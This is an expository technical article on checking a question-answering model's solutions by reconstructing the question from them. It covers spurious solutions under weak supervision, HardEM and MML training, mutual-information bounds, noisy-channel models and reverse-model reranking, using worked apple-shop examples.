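# Checking a learned solution by reconstructing the question from it

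## Right answers reached by wrong solutions

Question reconstruction checks the solutions that a question-answering model produces. One model reads a question and produces a solution, which is the derivation behind its answer. The solution may be an equation, a database query, a marked span of text or a written chain of reasoning. A second model then tries to recover the question from the solution alone. If it fails, the solution probably answers a different question. Researchers developed the check for training, where a model often sees correct final answers but no correct solutions, so it can learn from solutions that reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

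Suppose a shop sells 12 apples on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, and customers return 4. How many more apples did the shop sell on Monday than on Tuesday? The correct solution is 12 − 8 = 4. But a model can also get 4 by copying the number of returned apples from the text, or by computing 8 − 4, which subtracts the returns from Tuesday's sales. Both are spurious solutions, meaning that they yield the correct answer without answering the question, and a grader who sees only the final answer cannot distinguish them from the correct solution.

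A model that has learned to copy the number of returns can get the next question wrong. If another shop sells 15 apples and then 9, with 2 returned, it will answer 2 instead of 6. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example from a task where a model turns instructions into small programs. The instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue, but a program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 happens to produce the same final scene. A model that trains on this program learns that "man in the yellow hat" means "red shirt".

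Researchers call training with final answers but no solutions *weak supervision*. It is attractive because answers are much easier to collect than worked derivations. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) presents the method that is the main subject here. In its setup, a *solver* reads the question, along with any accompanying text or table, and produces a solution. A fixed procedure then executes the solution to get an answer, for instance by doing the sum or running the query. The *solution set* of a question contains every candidate solution that produces its correct answer. For arithmetic, one can build the set by trying every short equation over the numbers in the text and keeping those that give the correct answer. If single numbers and one-step sums are allowed, the apple question has exactly the three solutions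 above.

Real solution sets can be far bigger. On WikiSQL, a benchmark of questions that a solver answers by querying a table, Shao and colleagues count an average of 315 candidates per training question, though the median is only 4. One of these questions is which player played guard for Toronto in 1996–97. A query for the alphabetically first guard in the table also returns the right player, even though it doesn't mention Toronto or the year. In the task that Guu and colleagues studied, examples had an average of at least 1,600 programs that produced the correct result, nearly all of them spurious.

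### Choosing what to train on

The crudest rule is to take the first match. In reading tasks, where a solution is a span of text, this means training the solver on the first place where the answer string appears. On the apple text, this rule picks the copied 4, because the only "4" in the text is the number of returns. Still, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, found it a strong baseline on four reading datasets, perhaps because documents tend to mention the answer early.

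Maximum marginal likelihood (MML) avoids choosing at all. Write Z for the solution set and P(z | question) for the probability that the solver gives to solution z. MML training increases

log Σ P(z | question), with the sum running over every z in Z.

The sum is the solver's total probability of reaching the right answer by any solution. *DROP* (2019) introduced a benchmark of questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, along with a solver trained with MML. Min and colleagues have two objections to MML. First, the sum is at its maximum whenever all the probability is on members of Z, no matter which ones, so a solver that always copies the 4 does as well as one that always subtracts. Second, MML maximizes the sum, but at test time the solver outputs only its most probable solution.

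Their alternative, HardEM, replaces the sum with a maximum and increases log max P(z | question). (EM stands for expectation-maximization, a family of methods that alternate between guessing a hidden variable and fitting the model to the guess. The "hard" version commits to one guess.) At each update the solver scores every member of Z, and training treats the most probable one as the true solution. This assumes that only one member is right. On WikiSQL, test answer accuracy rose from 70.5% with MML to 83.9% with HardEM. Most of HardEM's correct answers also came from correct solutions. On the development questions it answered correctly, 88.5% of its queries were identical to the human-written ones, and some of the others were also valid.

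Still, the first objection to MML also applies to HardEM. A solver that copies the 4 with probability 1 maximizes both objectives. HardEM picks one solution, but its choice depends on the probabilities the solver already assigns.

A variant with a confidence threshold trains on the most probable solution only if its probability exceeds a cutoff, and skips the question otherwise. Shao and colleagues, who credit the method to *Neural Symbolic Reader* by Chen, Liang and colleagues, started the cutoff low enough to admit at least half of the training data in the first pass, then halved it after each pass. This is meant to train the solver first on questions where it gives one solution a high probability, so that it does better on the rest when they are added.

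### How an early mistake takes hold

Suppose the solver writes a solution one symbol at a time, and before training it picks each symbol uniformly from ten, regardless of the question. One of the ten symbols ends the solution. Copying the 4 takes two picks (the number, then the end symbol), so it has probability 1/100. Both 12 − 8 and 8 − 4 take four picks, so each has probability 1/10,000. Copying therefore starts out a hundred times more likely than the correct solution, only because it is shorter.

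HardEM now selects copying and trains only on that, not on the correct solution. The gap between their probabilities is probably wider the next time this question comes up, so HardEM selects copying again. MML does only slightly better, because it weights each member of Z by its share of the total probability, which here is about 98% for copying and about 1% for each subtraction. The threshold affects when training on the question starts, but by itself it does not change which solution is most probable.

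Guu and colleagues describe this loop as one where "the rich get richer". They also point out that when nobody can list the solution set in advance, the solver has to search among its own outputs and may never find a correct solution that has low probability. They address these problems by adding randomness to the search and spreading the weight more evenly over the solutions that reach the right answer. With fully equal weights, 12 − 8 would get a third of the update instead of 1%, but two thirds would still go to spurious solutions. With 1,600 candidates, the correct solution's share would be much smaller.

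What can rescue the solver is the rest of the training data. Subtracting one day's sales from another's gives the right answer to many "how many more" questions, while copying the returns works only by coincidence, so updates from other questions should favor subtraction. Min and colleagues show something like this happening. One DROP question asks how much longer one kicker's longest field goal was than another's only one. The right equation is 40 − 36, but 41 − 37 and 10 − 6 also give 4. Their solver began with small and roughly equal probabilities for these, ranked 40 − 36 first by step 8,000, slipped to the wrong equation 37 − 36 at step 16,000, and was back on the right one at step 32,000. (They also mixed some MML updates into HardEM training on reading tasks, to keep it from getting stuck.)

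So confidence is often good enough when coincidences are rare and differ from one question to the next, but neither condition is guaranteed. When Shao and colleagues trained on only the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the largest solution sets, HardEM's solution accuracy fell below 14%, with or without the threshold.

### The same problem with language models

Large language models now learn much of their reasoning from reinforcement learning on final answers. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a question, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the chains with correct answers more likely. This resembles the older setting. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of all the solutions that reach that answer. Guu and colleagues pointed out that this is the sum inside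 MML's logarithm. Nobody lists the solution set for free-form reasoning, but it still includes chains like "4 apples came back, so the difference is 4".

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when the reward depends only on the answer, many different policies can be optimal at once. A policy here is the model's rule for choosing the next token. Xu splits the reward that the developer really wants into a part that training uses (the answer is correct) and a part that is missing (the reasoning is valid). Xu then proves that a policy can be optimal for the first part and still strictly suboptimal for the whole. The theorem requires the fairly mild condition that, at some point the policy actually reaches, some next token is both optimal for the training reward and better than the policy's average behavior on the missing part. Xu calls the result the "clever slacker", a model that guesses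 or retrieves the answer and then writes a plausible justification for it. On this account, spurious reasoning doesn't require training to go wrong, because a model that produces it can still receive the highest possible reward.

Xu also shows that when two continuations earn equal reward, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one strictly better. Even a weak signal in favor of valid reasoning can therefore break the tie toward it. But a small bonus for brevity, which developers add to save computation, would favor copying the 4 over doing the subtraction.

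These theorems concern fully optimized policies, so they don't establish how often real models reason spuriously. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge solutions with correct answers, and found invalid reasoning in 20% to 40% of them across three models. When they trained one model with reinforcement learning, its answer accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct-answer solutions with invalid reasoning stayed at around 30%. Penalizing these flawed solutions slowed the early gains but improved accuracy later, which suggests that they help a weak model at first and then limit its progress. I would treat the exact percentages as approximate.

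The share of right answers judged to come from wrong solutions depends on the judge, and Ding and colleagues found that many judge models flag minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. One invalid step also doesn't make a whole solution spurious.

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, did not use a judge. They kept the first 90% of the reasoning in solutions to math problems and had the model finish from there several times. For short solutions to hard problems that had originally ended in the right answer, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average. In those cases the reasoning had not determined the answer, and the model had partly guessed. The test is good at catching guesses, but it would miss a model that has thoroughly learned to copy the 4, because the model would copy it again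 on every restart.

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the rewards themselves. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each problem in a set of math and coding problems. Human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, scored the validity of the intermediate steps separately from the final answer. These scores sort the solutions into four groups, shown here with apple versions added.

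| Group | Reasoning | Answer | Apple version | Reward under existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near ideal | valid | correct | 12 − 8 = 4 | high |
| Lucky guess | flawed | correct | 4 came back, so 4 | close to near ideal |
| Near-miss | largely valid | wrong | 12 − 8 = 5 | close to fully bad |
| Fully bad | flawed | wrong | 12 + 8 = 20 | low |

A lucky guess is the same thing as a spurious solution. For a reward based only on the answer, the last column is true by definition. The result for process reward models is more informative, because they score the individual steps of a solution and one might expect that to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested two of these models and found the same pattern, with scores that tracked the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. They suspect the cause is the training data, which developers typically filter by whether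 the final answer was correct. Two reward models and one solver are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model that scores steps can still reward lucky guesses.

### The reverse check

None of these signals directly uses the evidence in the question itself. Shao and colleagues observe that a question usually contains clues about how to derive its answer, and that a wrong solution tends to fit those clues badly. They therefore add a *reverse model*, also called the question reconstructor, which predicts the question from the accompanying text and a solution. They train it alongside the solver and use it to pick the solution that the solver learns from, which led to more correct solutions in their experiments. The apple example shows why this could work. Someone who saw the shop's figures and the solution 12 − 8, but not the question, could easily guess "how many more on Monday than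 on Tuesday?" From the copied 4, they would naturally guess "how many apples did customers return?", and from 8 − 4, something about Tuesday's sales after returns.

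## What the reverse score measures: mutual information between question and solution

Training on this check requires a number for how well the question can be recovered from a solution. The simplest *reverse score* is log P(question | solution), the log-probability that the reverse model assigns to the original question given the solution. Shao and colleagues derive it from *mutual information*, which measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

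Uncertainty here means entropy, H(x), which is the average of −log P(x). If a text comes with one of four equally likely questions, the entropy of the question is log 4, or 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(x | y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains after seeing y. Mutual information is the difference, I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y). If a solution always narrows the four questions down to two equally likely ones, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the solution carries 1 bit of information about the question.

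### Deriving the score

Write q for the question, a for its correct answer, d for the accompanying text or table, and z for the solution. Shao and colleagues look for the solver that maximizes

I((q, a); z | d).

This is the information that the solution gives about the question and answer to someone who already has the text. By definition,

I((q, a); z | d) = H(q, a | d) − H(q, a | d, z).

The term H(q, a | d) is the uncertainty about which question and answer go with the text before anyone sees a solution. It depends only on the dataset, so training the solver can't change it, and Shao and colleagues drop it. What remains is to make H(q, a | d, z) small, which is the same as making the average of

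log P(q, a | d, z)

large. The average runs over the training examples and, within each example, over the solver's solutions. Shao and colleagues weight these solutions by the solver's probabilities, restricted to the solution set and rescaled to sum to 1. If the solver gives probability 0.02 to 12 − 8, 0.05 to copying the 4 and 0.03 to 8 − 4, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Solutions with a wrong answer get weight zero.

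The trouble is that P(q, a | d, z) is intractable. Getting it from the solver by Bayes' rule would require the solver's probability of z on every question that someone could ask about the text. Shao and colleagues therefore replace it with

1[z gives a] × P(q | d, z), where the second factor comes from the reverse model.

The first factor is 1 if executing z produces the answer a, and 0 otherwise. Factoring out the answer is exact because the text and the solution together determine it. Only members of the solution set have any weight, and for them the factor is 1, so its logarithm is 0. The objective therefore reduces to the average of log P(q | d, z), which is the reverse score.

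### What the replacement costs

The reverse model is only an approximation, so the new objective is no longer exactly the mutual information (minus a constant). Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), give the general result that covers this case. Take any two variables x and y, and any model r(x | y) that tries to recover x from y. Then

I(x; y) ≥ H(x) + average of log r(x | y).

The proof starts from the true mutual information, which is H(x) plus the average of log p(x | y), where p is the true distribution. Subtracting the right-hand side leaves the average of log p(x | y) − log r(x | y). This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative and is zero only when r and p agree. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) writes this gap as a separate term, which makes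 it clear that the gap is due entirely to the reverse model's error. A bad reverse model underestimates how informative solutions are on average, but it can overestimate how informative a particular solution is about its question.

Shao and colleagues split their objective in the same way, into the average reverse score and the average error of the reverse model. They alternate between training the reverse model on solutions sampled from the solver, which reduces the error, and training the solver to produce solutions with high reverse scores. Barber and Agakov used the same alternation and compared it to the EM algorithm.

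For a fixed reverse model, the average reverse score on a question is largest when all the weight is on the best-scoring solution, and Shao and colleagues train the solver on that solution. This training also raises the solution's actual probability. The objective alone doesn't ensure this, because the weights are rescaled within the solution set, so a solver could maximize the mutual information while rarely reaching the right answer.

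Barber and Agakov also prove a result that fits the name "question reconstruction". When x goes through the encoder to give y, and y goes through r to give a reconstruction of x, raising their bound also raises a lower bound on the average log-probability that the reconstruction is correct. Here that means a question that goes through the solver and back through the reverse model is more likely to come out as the same question.

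Mutual information is symmetric, so one could instead use its forward form, the average of log P(z | q) − log P(z), which needs no reverse model. But P(z) is the solver's probability of a solution averaged over all questions about the text, which is also hard to compute. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), which uses learned prefixes to vary a language model's reasoning, uses the reverse form for a similar reason, since the forward form would require averaging over many prefixes for each question.

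### Ranking the solutions of one question

Mutual information is an average over questions, but choosing a solution requires a score for one question and one solution. *Pointwise* mutual information is the same quantity for a single pair, and *PromptNCE* (2026) calls it the natural quantity for scoring pairs of texts by how informative they are about each other. Leaving out d, since everything here takes the text as given, it is

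log P(q, z) − log P(q) − log P(z) = log P(z | q) − log P(z).

Bayes' rule connects this to the reverse score:

log P(q | z) = log P(q) + [log P(z | q) − log P(z)].

The bracket is the pointwise mutual information, and log P(q) is the same for every candidate solution of a given question. So ranking solutions by reverse score is the same as ranking them by pointwise mutual information. (Poole and colleagues make the equivalent point about the bound: when H(x) is unknown, one can't say how much information y carries about x, but one can still compare different y's.)

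The ranking can differ from the solver's, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the apple question makes up 5% of the questions people ask about the text, and the solver behaves as follows.

| Solution | Solver's probability on this question | Solver's average probability over all questions | Ratio | Probability of this question given the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.50 |
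| copy the 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 8 − 4 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.15 |

HardEM would train on copying the 4, because the solver assigns that solution the highest probability. But the solver copies the 4 on a quarter of all questions, so copying is weak evidence about which question it was answering. The solver rarely computes 12 − 8, and this question accounts for half the times it does. The reverse score therefore ranks 12 − 8 first.

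One can also apply only part of the penalty for being common, by ranking solutions by

log P(z | q) − w log P(z),

with w between 0 and 1. At w = 0 this is the solver's own ranking, and at w = 1 it is the reverse score's ranking. The solution 12 − 8 overtakes copying when w × log(0.25/0.02) exceeds log(0.5/0.2), which happens at w ≈ 0.36. It has already passed 8 − 4 by then, at w ≈ 0.25, so the top choice goes directly from copying to the correct solution.

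This weighted form comes from work on chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted to stop models from replying "I don't know" to everything. When they asked their baseline "How old are you?", that was its highest-ranked reply, while "Twenty-five" came much further down. "I don't know" is a likely reply to almost any message, so subtracting w log P(reply) pushes it down the list. They also substitute Bayes' rule into the weighted form and get, up to a constant,

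(1 − w) log P(z | q) + w log P(q | z).

So w is the weight on the reverse score in its mixture with the solver's own score. In the apple example, w has to reach about 36% to change the choice.

The two formulas are algebraically identical, but they gave different results in practice. When Li, Galley and colleagues tested them on Twitter conversations, the baseline had a BLEU score (overlap with human-written replies) of 4.31, compared with 4.86 when they subtracted log P(reply) and 5.22 when they used a reverse model. On film subtitles, subtraction did better than the reverse model, scoring 1.74 to its 1.44, against a baseline of 1.28. Part of the reason is that the implementations differed. Subtraction made some replies ungrammatical, because it penalizes common text and fluent text is common, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words. The reverse model can score only complete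 replies, so they used it to rerank a list of finished ones. A more basic reason to expect a difference is that the algebra assumes P(z | q), P(z) and P(q | z) all come from one consistent distribution, and separately trained models don't satisfy this.

*MITS* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the subtraction form to reasoning by large language models. It computes the log-probability of each step in a solution with and without the question in context, then sums the differences. A step like "let's look at the numbers" is about equally likely either way and adds almost nothing, while a step that makes sense only for this question adds a lot. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several implicit steps, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.8% accuracy with this method, versus 68.7% with a majority vote over sampled solutions. The method also includes a search procedure and a vote,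 so the gain can't be attributed to the score alone.

They added the vote because they worried that the top-scoring chain might reflect a spurious correlation between the question and some of the chain's steps. The vote multiplies each chain's score by the share of top chains that reach the same answer. This can help when spurious chains reach different wrong answers, but it doesn't help with the apple question, where all three solutions give 4.

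### What an exact reversal can't add

A better reverse model does not always give a better check. In the derivation, a perfect reverse model makes the bound exact, but a model that perfectly inverts the solver contains no information that the solver lacks. Everything in the apple table follows from the solver's own probabilities and the frequency of the questions. The reversal only penalizes solutions that the solver would also give to many other questions.

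That penalty helps if spurious solutions are more generic than correct ones, as copying was in the table, but they aren't always. Suppose people also often ask how many fewer apples the shop sold on Tuesday, or by how much sales fell. The correct solution to both is again 12 − 8. If this raises the solver's average probability of 12 − 8 from 0.02 to 0.2, that solution's ratio falls from 10 to 1 and it ranks last, behind both spurious solutions. It is still just as valid, but it no longer identifies the exact wording of the question.

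A solver can also be consistently wrong. Suppose that all the returned apples were from Tuesday and that people ask only two questions, equally often: how many more apples the shop sold on Monday than on Tuesday, and how many of Tuesday's apples customers kept. The correct solutions are 12 − 8 and 8 − 4, and both answers are 4. A solver that swaps them, computing 8 − 4 for the first question and 12 − 8 for the second, always gets the right answer, and each solution identifies its question with certainty. The mutual information is 1 bit, which is the highest possible value and the same as for a correct solver. A reverse model that fits this solver perfectly will reconstruct both questions from the wrong equations.

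Other training data makes the swap unlikely in practice. At the shop that sells 15 apples and then 9, with 2 returned, the swapped solution to the first question is 9 − 2 = 7. The correct answer is 6, so this solution isn't in the solution set. A reverse model trained on both shops can therefore learn that "how many more on Monday than on Tuesday" goes with subtracting one day's sales from the other's, and apply this to the shop where the answers coincide. It may also have learned something about the connection in earlier training. Shao and colleagues build their reverse model from BART, a language model pretrained on general text, to capture such connections better.

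The mutual information captures none of this, since it treats each text separately. So some of the slack in the bound is useful, because a reverse model can differ from the solver by better capturing how questions and solutions go together. The training procedure partly works against this, since one of its two steps pulls the reverse model toward the solver's current behavior.

High mutual information doesn't imply validity, even with a very knowledgeable reverse model. The ratio in the apple table can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, which it reaches when the solution determines the question completely. The correct solution's ratio is only half that. A written solution can come close to 20 by repeating the question: "We want to know how many more apples the shop sold on Monday than on Tuesday. 4 came back, so the answer is 4." The reverse model assigns the question a probability close to 1, so this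 invalid solution scores higher than 12 − 8. Such copying is much easier in free-form reasoning than in equations.

### The noisy channel

A much older use of reverse probabilities is the *noisy channel*, which goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. It treats the input as a garbled version of the output one wants to recover. To translate a German sentence x into English, for example, one imagines that the writer had an English sentence y in mind and that a noisy channel turned it into x. The best translation is then the y that maximizes P(x | y) × P(y).

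Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, built this with neural networks. They give two main reasons for preferring it to a direct model of P(y | x). First, P(y) can be trained on text that has no paired input, which is usually easier to find. Second, the output is scored on how well it predicts the whole input, whereas a direct model can learn to rely on the words it has already written and neglect the input. When they trained models to write headlines from 1 million pairs, a direct model scored 31.25 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the real headline. The noisy channel scored 31.96, which rose to 32.65 when its headline model was trained on 3.8 million headlines. With 3.8 million pairs, its advantage over the direct model shrank to 0.3 points. In translation, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine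 Translation*, found gains of up to 3.2 BLEU points from German to English, using language models trained on billions of words.

These results don't support pointwise mutual information, because the noisy channel multiplies the reverse probability by P(z), which cancels the penalty for common solutions. With the numbers in the apple table, P(q | z) × P(z) is 0.010 for 12 − 8, 0.025 for copying and 0.015 for 8 − 4, so copying again scores highest. By Bayes' rule the product equals P(z | q) × P(q), and P(q) is the same for every solution, so with exact probabilities a noisy channel always ranks solutions the same way as the direct model. The gains in translation and headline writing must come from extra data and from the component models making different errors.

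A reverse model can help even without any penalty for generic solutions, because its mistakes differ from the solver's. Yu and colleagues got their best results on headlines with a weighted sum of the direct score, the reverse score, log P(y) and a length term. The weighted form above is this sum with the last two weights set to zero.

### Using the reverse score as a reward

One can also fine-tune a language model to produce high-scoring solutions, instead of picking a single solution. The usual setup maximizes the average reward while limiting the new model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original. The optimal new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones times exp(α × reward), where α is larger if the limit is looser.

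*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan et al., 2024) uses this to compare two rewards. The paper studies language models that score a query given a response, including some that read text backwards. It presents its results as two lemmas.

- If the reward is the model's own log P(z | q), the new probabilities are proportional to P(z | q)^(1+α).
- If the reward is a reverse model's log P(q | z), the new probabilities are proportional to P(z | q) × P(q | z)^α.

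Rewarding a model for its own confidence therefore only exaggerates the differences between the probabilities it already assigns. In the apple example with α = 1, the probability of copying rises from 0.50 to 0.66, while that of 12 − 8 falls from 0.20 to 0.11. No value of α can change the ranking. With the reverse reward and the same α, the probability of 12 − 8 rises to 0.51 and that of copying falls to 0.26. The order flips at α ≈ 0.57, which corresponds to w ≈ 0.36 in the weighted form because w = α/(1 + α).

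Yerram and colleagues describe the result for the forward reward as a change of temperature, the setting that makes a language model's choices more or less random. This is true if temperature is applied to whole solutions, but language models usually apply it one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), the distributions differ because token-level temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far, whereas raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power rescales them only once.

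The difference can matter for reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) has a toy example where a model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Raising these to the fourth power, as a temperature of 0.25 does, makes the model guess about 84% of the time. But if planning always leads to one answer, while guessing splits evenly among three, the four complete outputs have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Raising those to the fourth power makes the model plan about 84% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that, in general, powers of whole sequences favor tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favors tokens with many unlikely ones. So a forward reward can change which first step is most common, even though it never changes the ranking of complete solutions.

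The lemma about the reverse reward shows that the new distribution is different, but it doesn't show that it is better. Yerram and colleagues address this with a theorem about a toy setting. In this setting, the forward model errs by correctly answering a question that differs from the real one in a single position, and the reverse model errs by confusing answers that differ in a single position. If the correct answers to any two different questions differ in more than one position, training with the reverse reward removes every wrong answer.

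Multiplying the forward and reverse probabilities helps because each model rules out the other's errors. A wrong answer from the forward model belongs to a neighboring question, and no correct answer to the real question is close enough to it for the reverse model to confuse the two. The reverse model therefore gives the real question zero probability, which makes the product zero. An exact reversal of the forward model couldn't rule out the wrong answer, because it gives some probability to the question whenever the forward model gives some probability to the answer. All of the benefit comes from assuming that the two models err differently.

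The assumption about answers is also strong. "How many more on Monday?" and "How many fewer on Tuesday?" are different questions with the same solution, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover "What is the sum of the two days' sales?" and "What is the difference of the two days' sales?", whose solutions, 12 + 8 and 12 − 8, differ by one symbol. Yerram and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are stylized and may not hold in practice.

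### Is the reverse direction more discriminating?

Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, argue that reverse scores should be better than forward ones at telling good solutions from bad. LEDOM is a language model that they trained to predict text from right to left, and they use it to rerank solutions to math problems. Their argument starts from an identity, with X as the prompt and Y as the response:

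H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X).

Responses with long chains of reasoning are usually longer and more varied than prompts, so H(Y) is larger than H(X). H(X | Y) is therefore smaller than H(Y | X), which means there is less uncertainty about the prompt given the response than about the response given the prompt. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reverse score is a "tighter evaluation signal" and better at separating correct responses from hallucinated ones.

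The identity is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Reranking depends on how much the score varies among candidate solutions to the same question, which H(X | Y) doesn't measure. Suppose every response begins by repeating the prompt word for word. Then H(X | Y) is zero, its lowest possible value, but every candidate gets the same score. Mutual information is also symmetric. If the prompt has 10 bits of entropy, the response has 100 and they share 8, then 2 bits of the prompt remain uncertain given the response and 92 bits of the response remain uncertain given the prompt, but each provides 8 bits of information about the other.

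The argument would also lead to the wrong conclusion if applied to the equations that Shao and colleagues work with. Equations like 12 − 8 are shorter and less varied than the questions they answer, so H(Y) is probably smaller than H(X), and the forward score should be tighter. Shao and colleagues nevertheless got more correct solutions with the reverse score.

A better argument for the reverse direction is that it always scores the same text, the question, so the incidental wording of a solution matters less. The forward probability of a long solution depends on every choice of wording, most of which has nothing to do with whether the solution fits the question. However, reverse models may be less accurate. In training on ordinary text, LEDOM had a higher loss than a forward model with the same architecture and data, even though the best achievable loss is the same in both directions. Yin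 and colleagues attribute this to the forward structure of language, where earlier words tend to be more informative about later ones than the reverse. They treat this asymmetry as separate from their entropy argument, but by Barber and Agakov's bound, any error in the reverse model's prediction of the question makes the score less reliable.

Yin and colleagues also prove a proposition about hallucinated responses. They score a response y to a prompt x by weighting the forward and reverse log-probabilities, (1 − w) log P(y | x) + w log P(x | y). If a correct response and a hallucinated one have comparable forward probabilities, and the reverse model gives the prompt a lower probability after the hallucinated one, then the correct response has the higher combined score for any w above 0.

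This assumes most of what it concludes. If the forward scores are equal and the reverse score is lower for the hallucinated response, then of course the sum is lower too. "Comparable" is also too weak for the claim about any w. If the hallucinated response is even slightly more probable in the forward direction, a small enough w leaves it on top. The general condition is that

w × (advantage of the correct response in reverse score) > (1 − w) × (its disadvantage in forward score).

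In the apple example, the correct solution is 5 times better in reverse and copying is 2.5 times better forward, which again gives the threshold of 0.36.

How often hallucinated responses have lower reverse scores is an empirical question. Yin and colleagues support the assumption with case studies. In one, the forward model's top candidate ignored that a download had to restart, and it got a low reverse score. One would expect the check to catch this kind of error, since the reverse model can't recover a condition that the solution leaves out. The check is less likely to catch an arithmetic slip, because the solution 12 − 8 = 5 identifies the question as clearly as 12 − 8 = 4 does. Such slips do no harm in Shao and colleagues' method, because solutions with wrong answers never enter the solution set. But a model that reranks solutions to new problems has no known answers to check against,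 so it can miss these slips.

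## Building the reverse model and scoring by likelihood

Computing log P(question | solution) requires a model that assigns a probability to the question given a solution. A developer can train a small model alongside the solver, prompt an existing language model to predict the question, or pretrain a language model on text in reverse order. A small trained model suits short formal solutions such as equations and database queries. Researchers have used prompted and reverse-pretrained language models for free-form responses, mostly to choose among several responses to the same request.

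### Training a small model alongside the solver

The reverse model that Shao and colleagues use, BART-base, has an encoder that reads an input and a decoder that writes an output. The encoder reads the accompanying text and one solution. The decoder then gives a probability to each token (word or word piece) of the question in turn, and the sum of the log-probabilities is the reverse score. Since the reverse model trains on the solver's own solutions, nobody has to write any for it, and it learns the conventions of the task, such as which kinds of question go with a minus sign. (A smaller model that had practiced only on restoring corrupted training questions did about as well as BART.)

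The simplest input to the reverse model, the text followed by the solution as written, fails when the same words appear twice in the text. For example, one question in DROP, the benchmark of counting and arithmetic questions, depends on the year in which the Battle of Powder River began. The passage mentions 1876 twice, once as the year the battle began and once as the year of an event during it. Only the mention of the battle's start is relevant, but the reverse model would give both the same score because they look the same when written out. On Quasar-T, a reading benchmark where the solution is a place in the text that contains the answer, all the candidates for a question have the same wording, so a reverse model given only the wording would score them all equally.

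Shao and colleagues solve this by changing how the encoder reads a solution.

1. The input consists of the text, a marker that starts the solution, and the solution.
2. A placeholder token replaces every part of the solution that comes from the text. On DROP this includes numbers, so 12 − 8 becomes "placeholder − placeholder". Operators and fixed constants stay as they are.
3. A mask restricts attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from other tokens.

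The mask works as follows.

| Token | Tokens it can draw on |
|---|---|
| Text | the rest of the text |
| Placeholder | only the part of the text it stands for |
| Rest of the solution | the solution, including its placeholders |

In the apple example, the first placeholder draws on the "12" in "12 apples on Monday". The encoder has mixed the surrounding words into its representation of that number, so the placeholder can represent something like "Monday's sales". If the solver copies the 4, the placeholder instead represents the number of returns. The question is much easier to guess from these representations than from the bare digits.

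The mask also stops the solution from influencing the text. Shao and colleagues reason that a solution shouldn't change what the text means, and that a solution's representation should depend mostly on its own logic. Because the mask keeps the text's representation the same for every candidate, an implementation could compute it once and reuse it for the whole solution set.

Some solutions also contain words from the question. On WikiSQL, the benchmark of questions about tables, the values in a query's conditions, such as "Toronto", come from the question. The reverse model doesn't see the question, so it can't look these values up, and they stay in its input as ordinary text. They make parts of the question very easy to reconstruct. This helps when the alternative is a query that ignores Toronto and returns the alphabetically first guard, but it could also favor a query with a redundant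 condition that happens to use another word from the question.

### Prompting a language model or pretraining one in reverse

Yerram and colleagues compared the two approaches for free-form responses. Their prompted model is an ordinary language model that takes the response as input and assigns a probability to the words "is the answer to" followed by the question. Including the connecting phrase in the score adds some noise, because the phrase follows some responses more naturally than others. Counting only the question's tokens would avoid this.

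The reverse-pretrained model learned from text in the opposite token order, so it predicts each token from the ones that come after it. For scoring, the input is a question followed by its answer. The model starts from the end, so it processes the whole answer before predicting the question from its last word to its first.

The main argument for reverse pretraining is that questions usually come before their answers in ordinary text, so a model that reads backwards gets much more practice at predicting questions from answers than a forward model does. The main argument against it is the extra training. *BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that a forward model can't be converted into a reverse one, because the reverse model needs its own training on reversed text. A prompted model needs no training, and it improves whenever someone releases a better language model.

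Yerram and colleagues tested both in 2024 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests. They sampled 16 responses to each request from Gemini-Pro-1.0 and kept the one with the highest score. A 2023 version of GPT-4 compared that response with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

| How the response was chosen | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
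|---|---|---|
| Reverse-pretrained model scores the question | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Prompted forward model scores the question | 29.2 | 22.7 |
| Gemini scores its own response | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| Single response, no choice | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Separate forward model scores the response | 24.3 | 17.1 |

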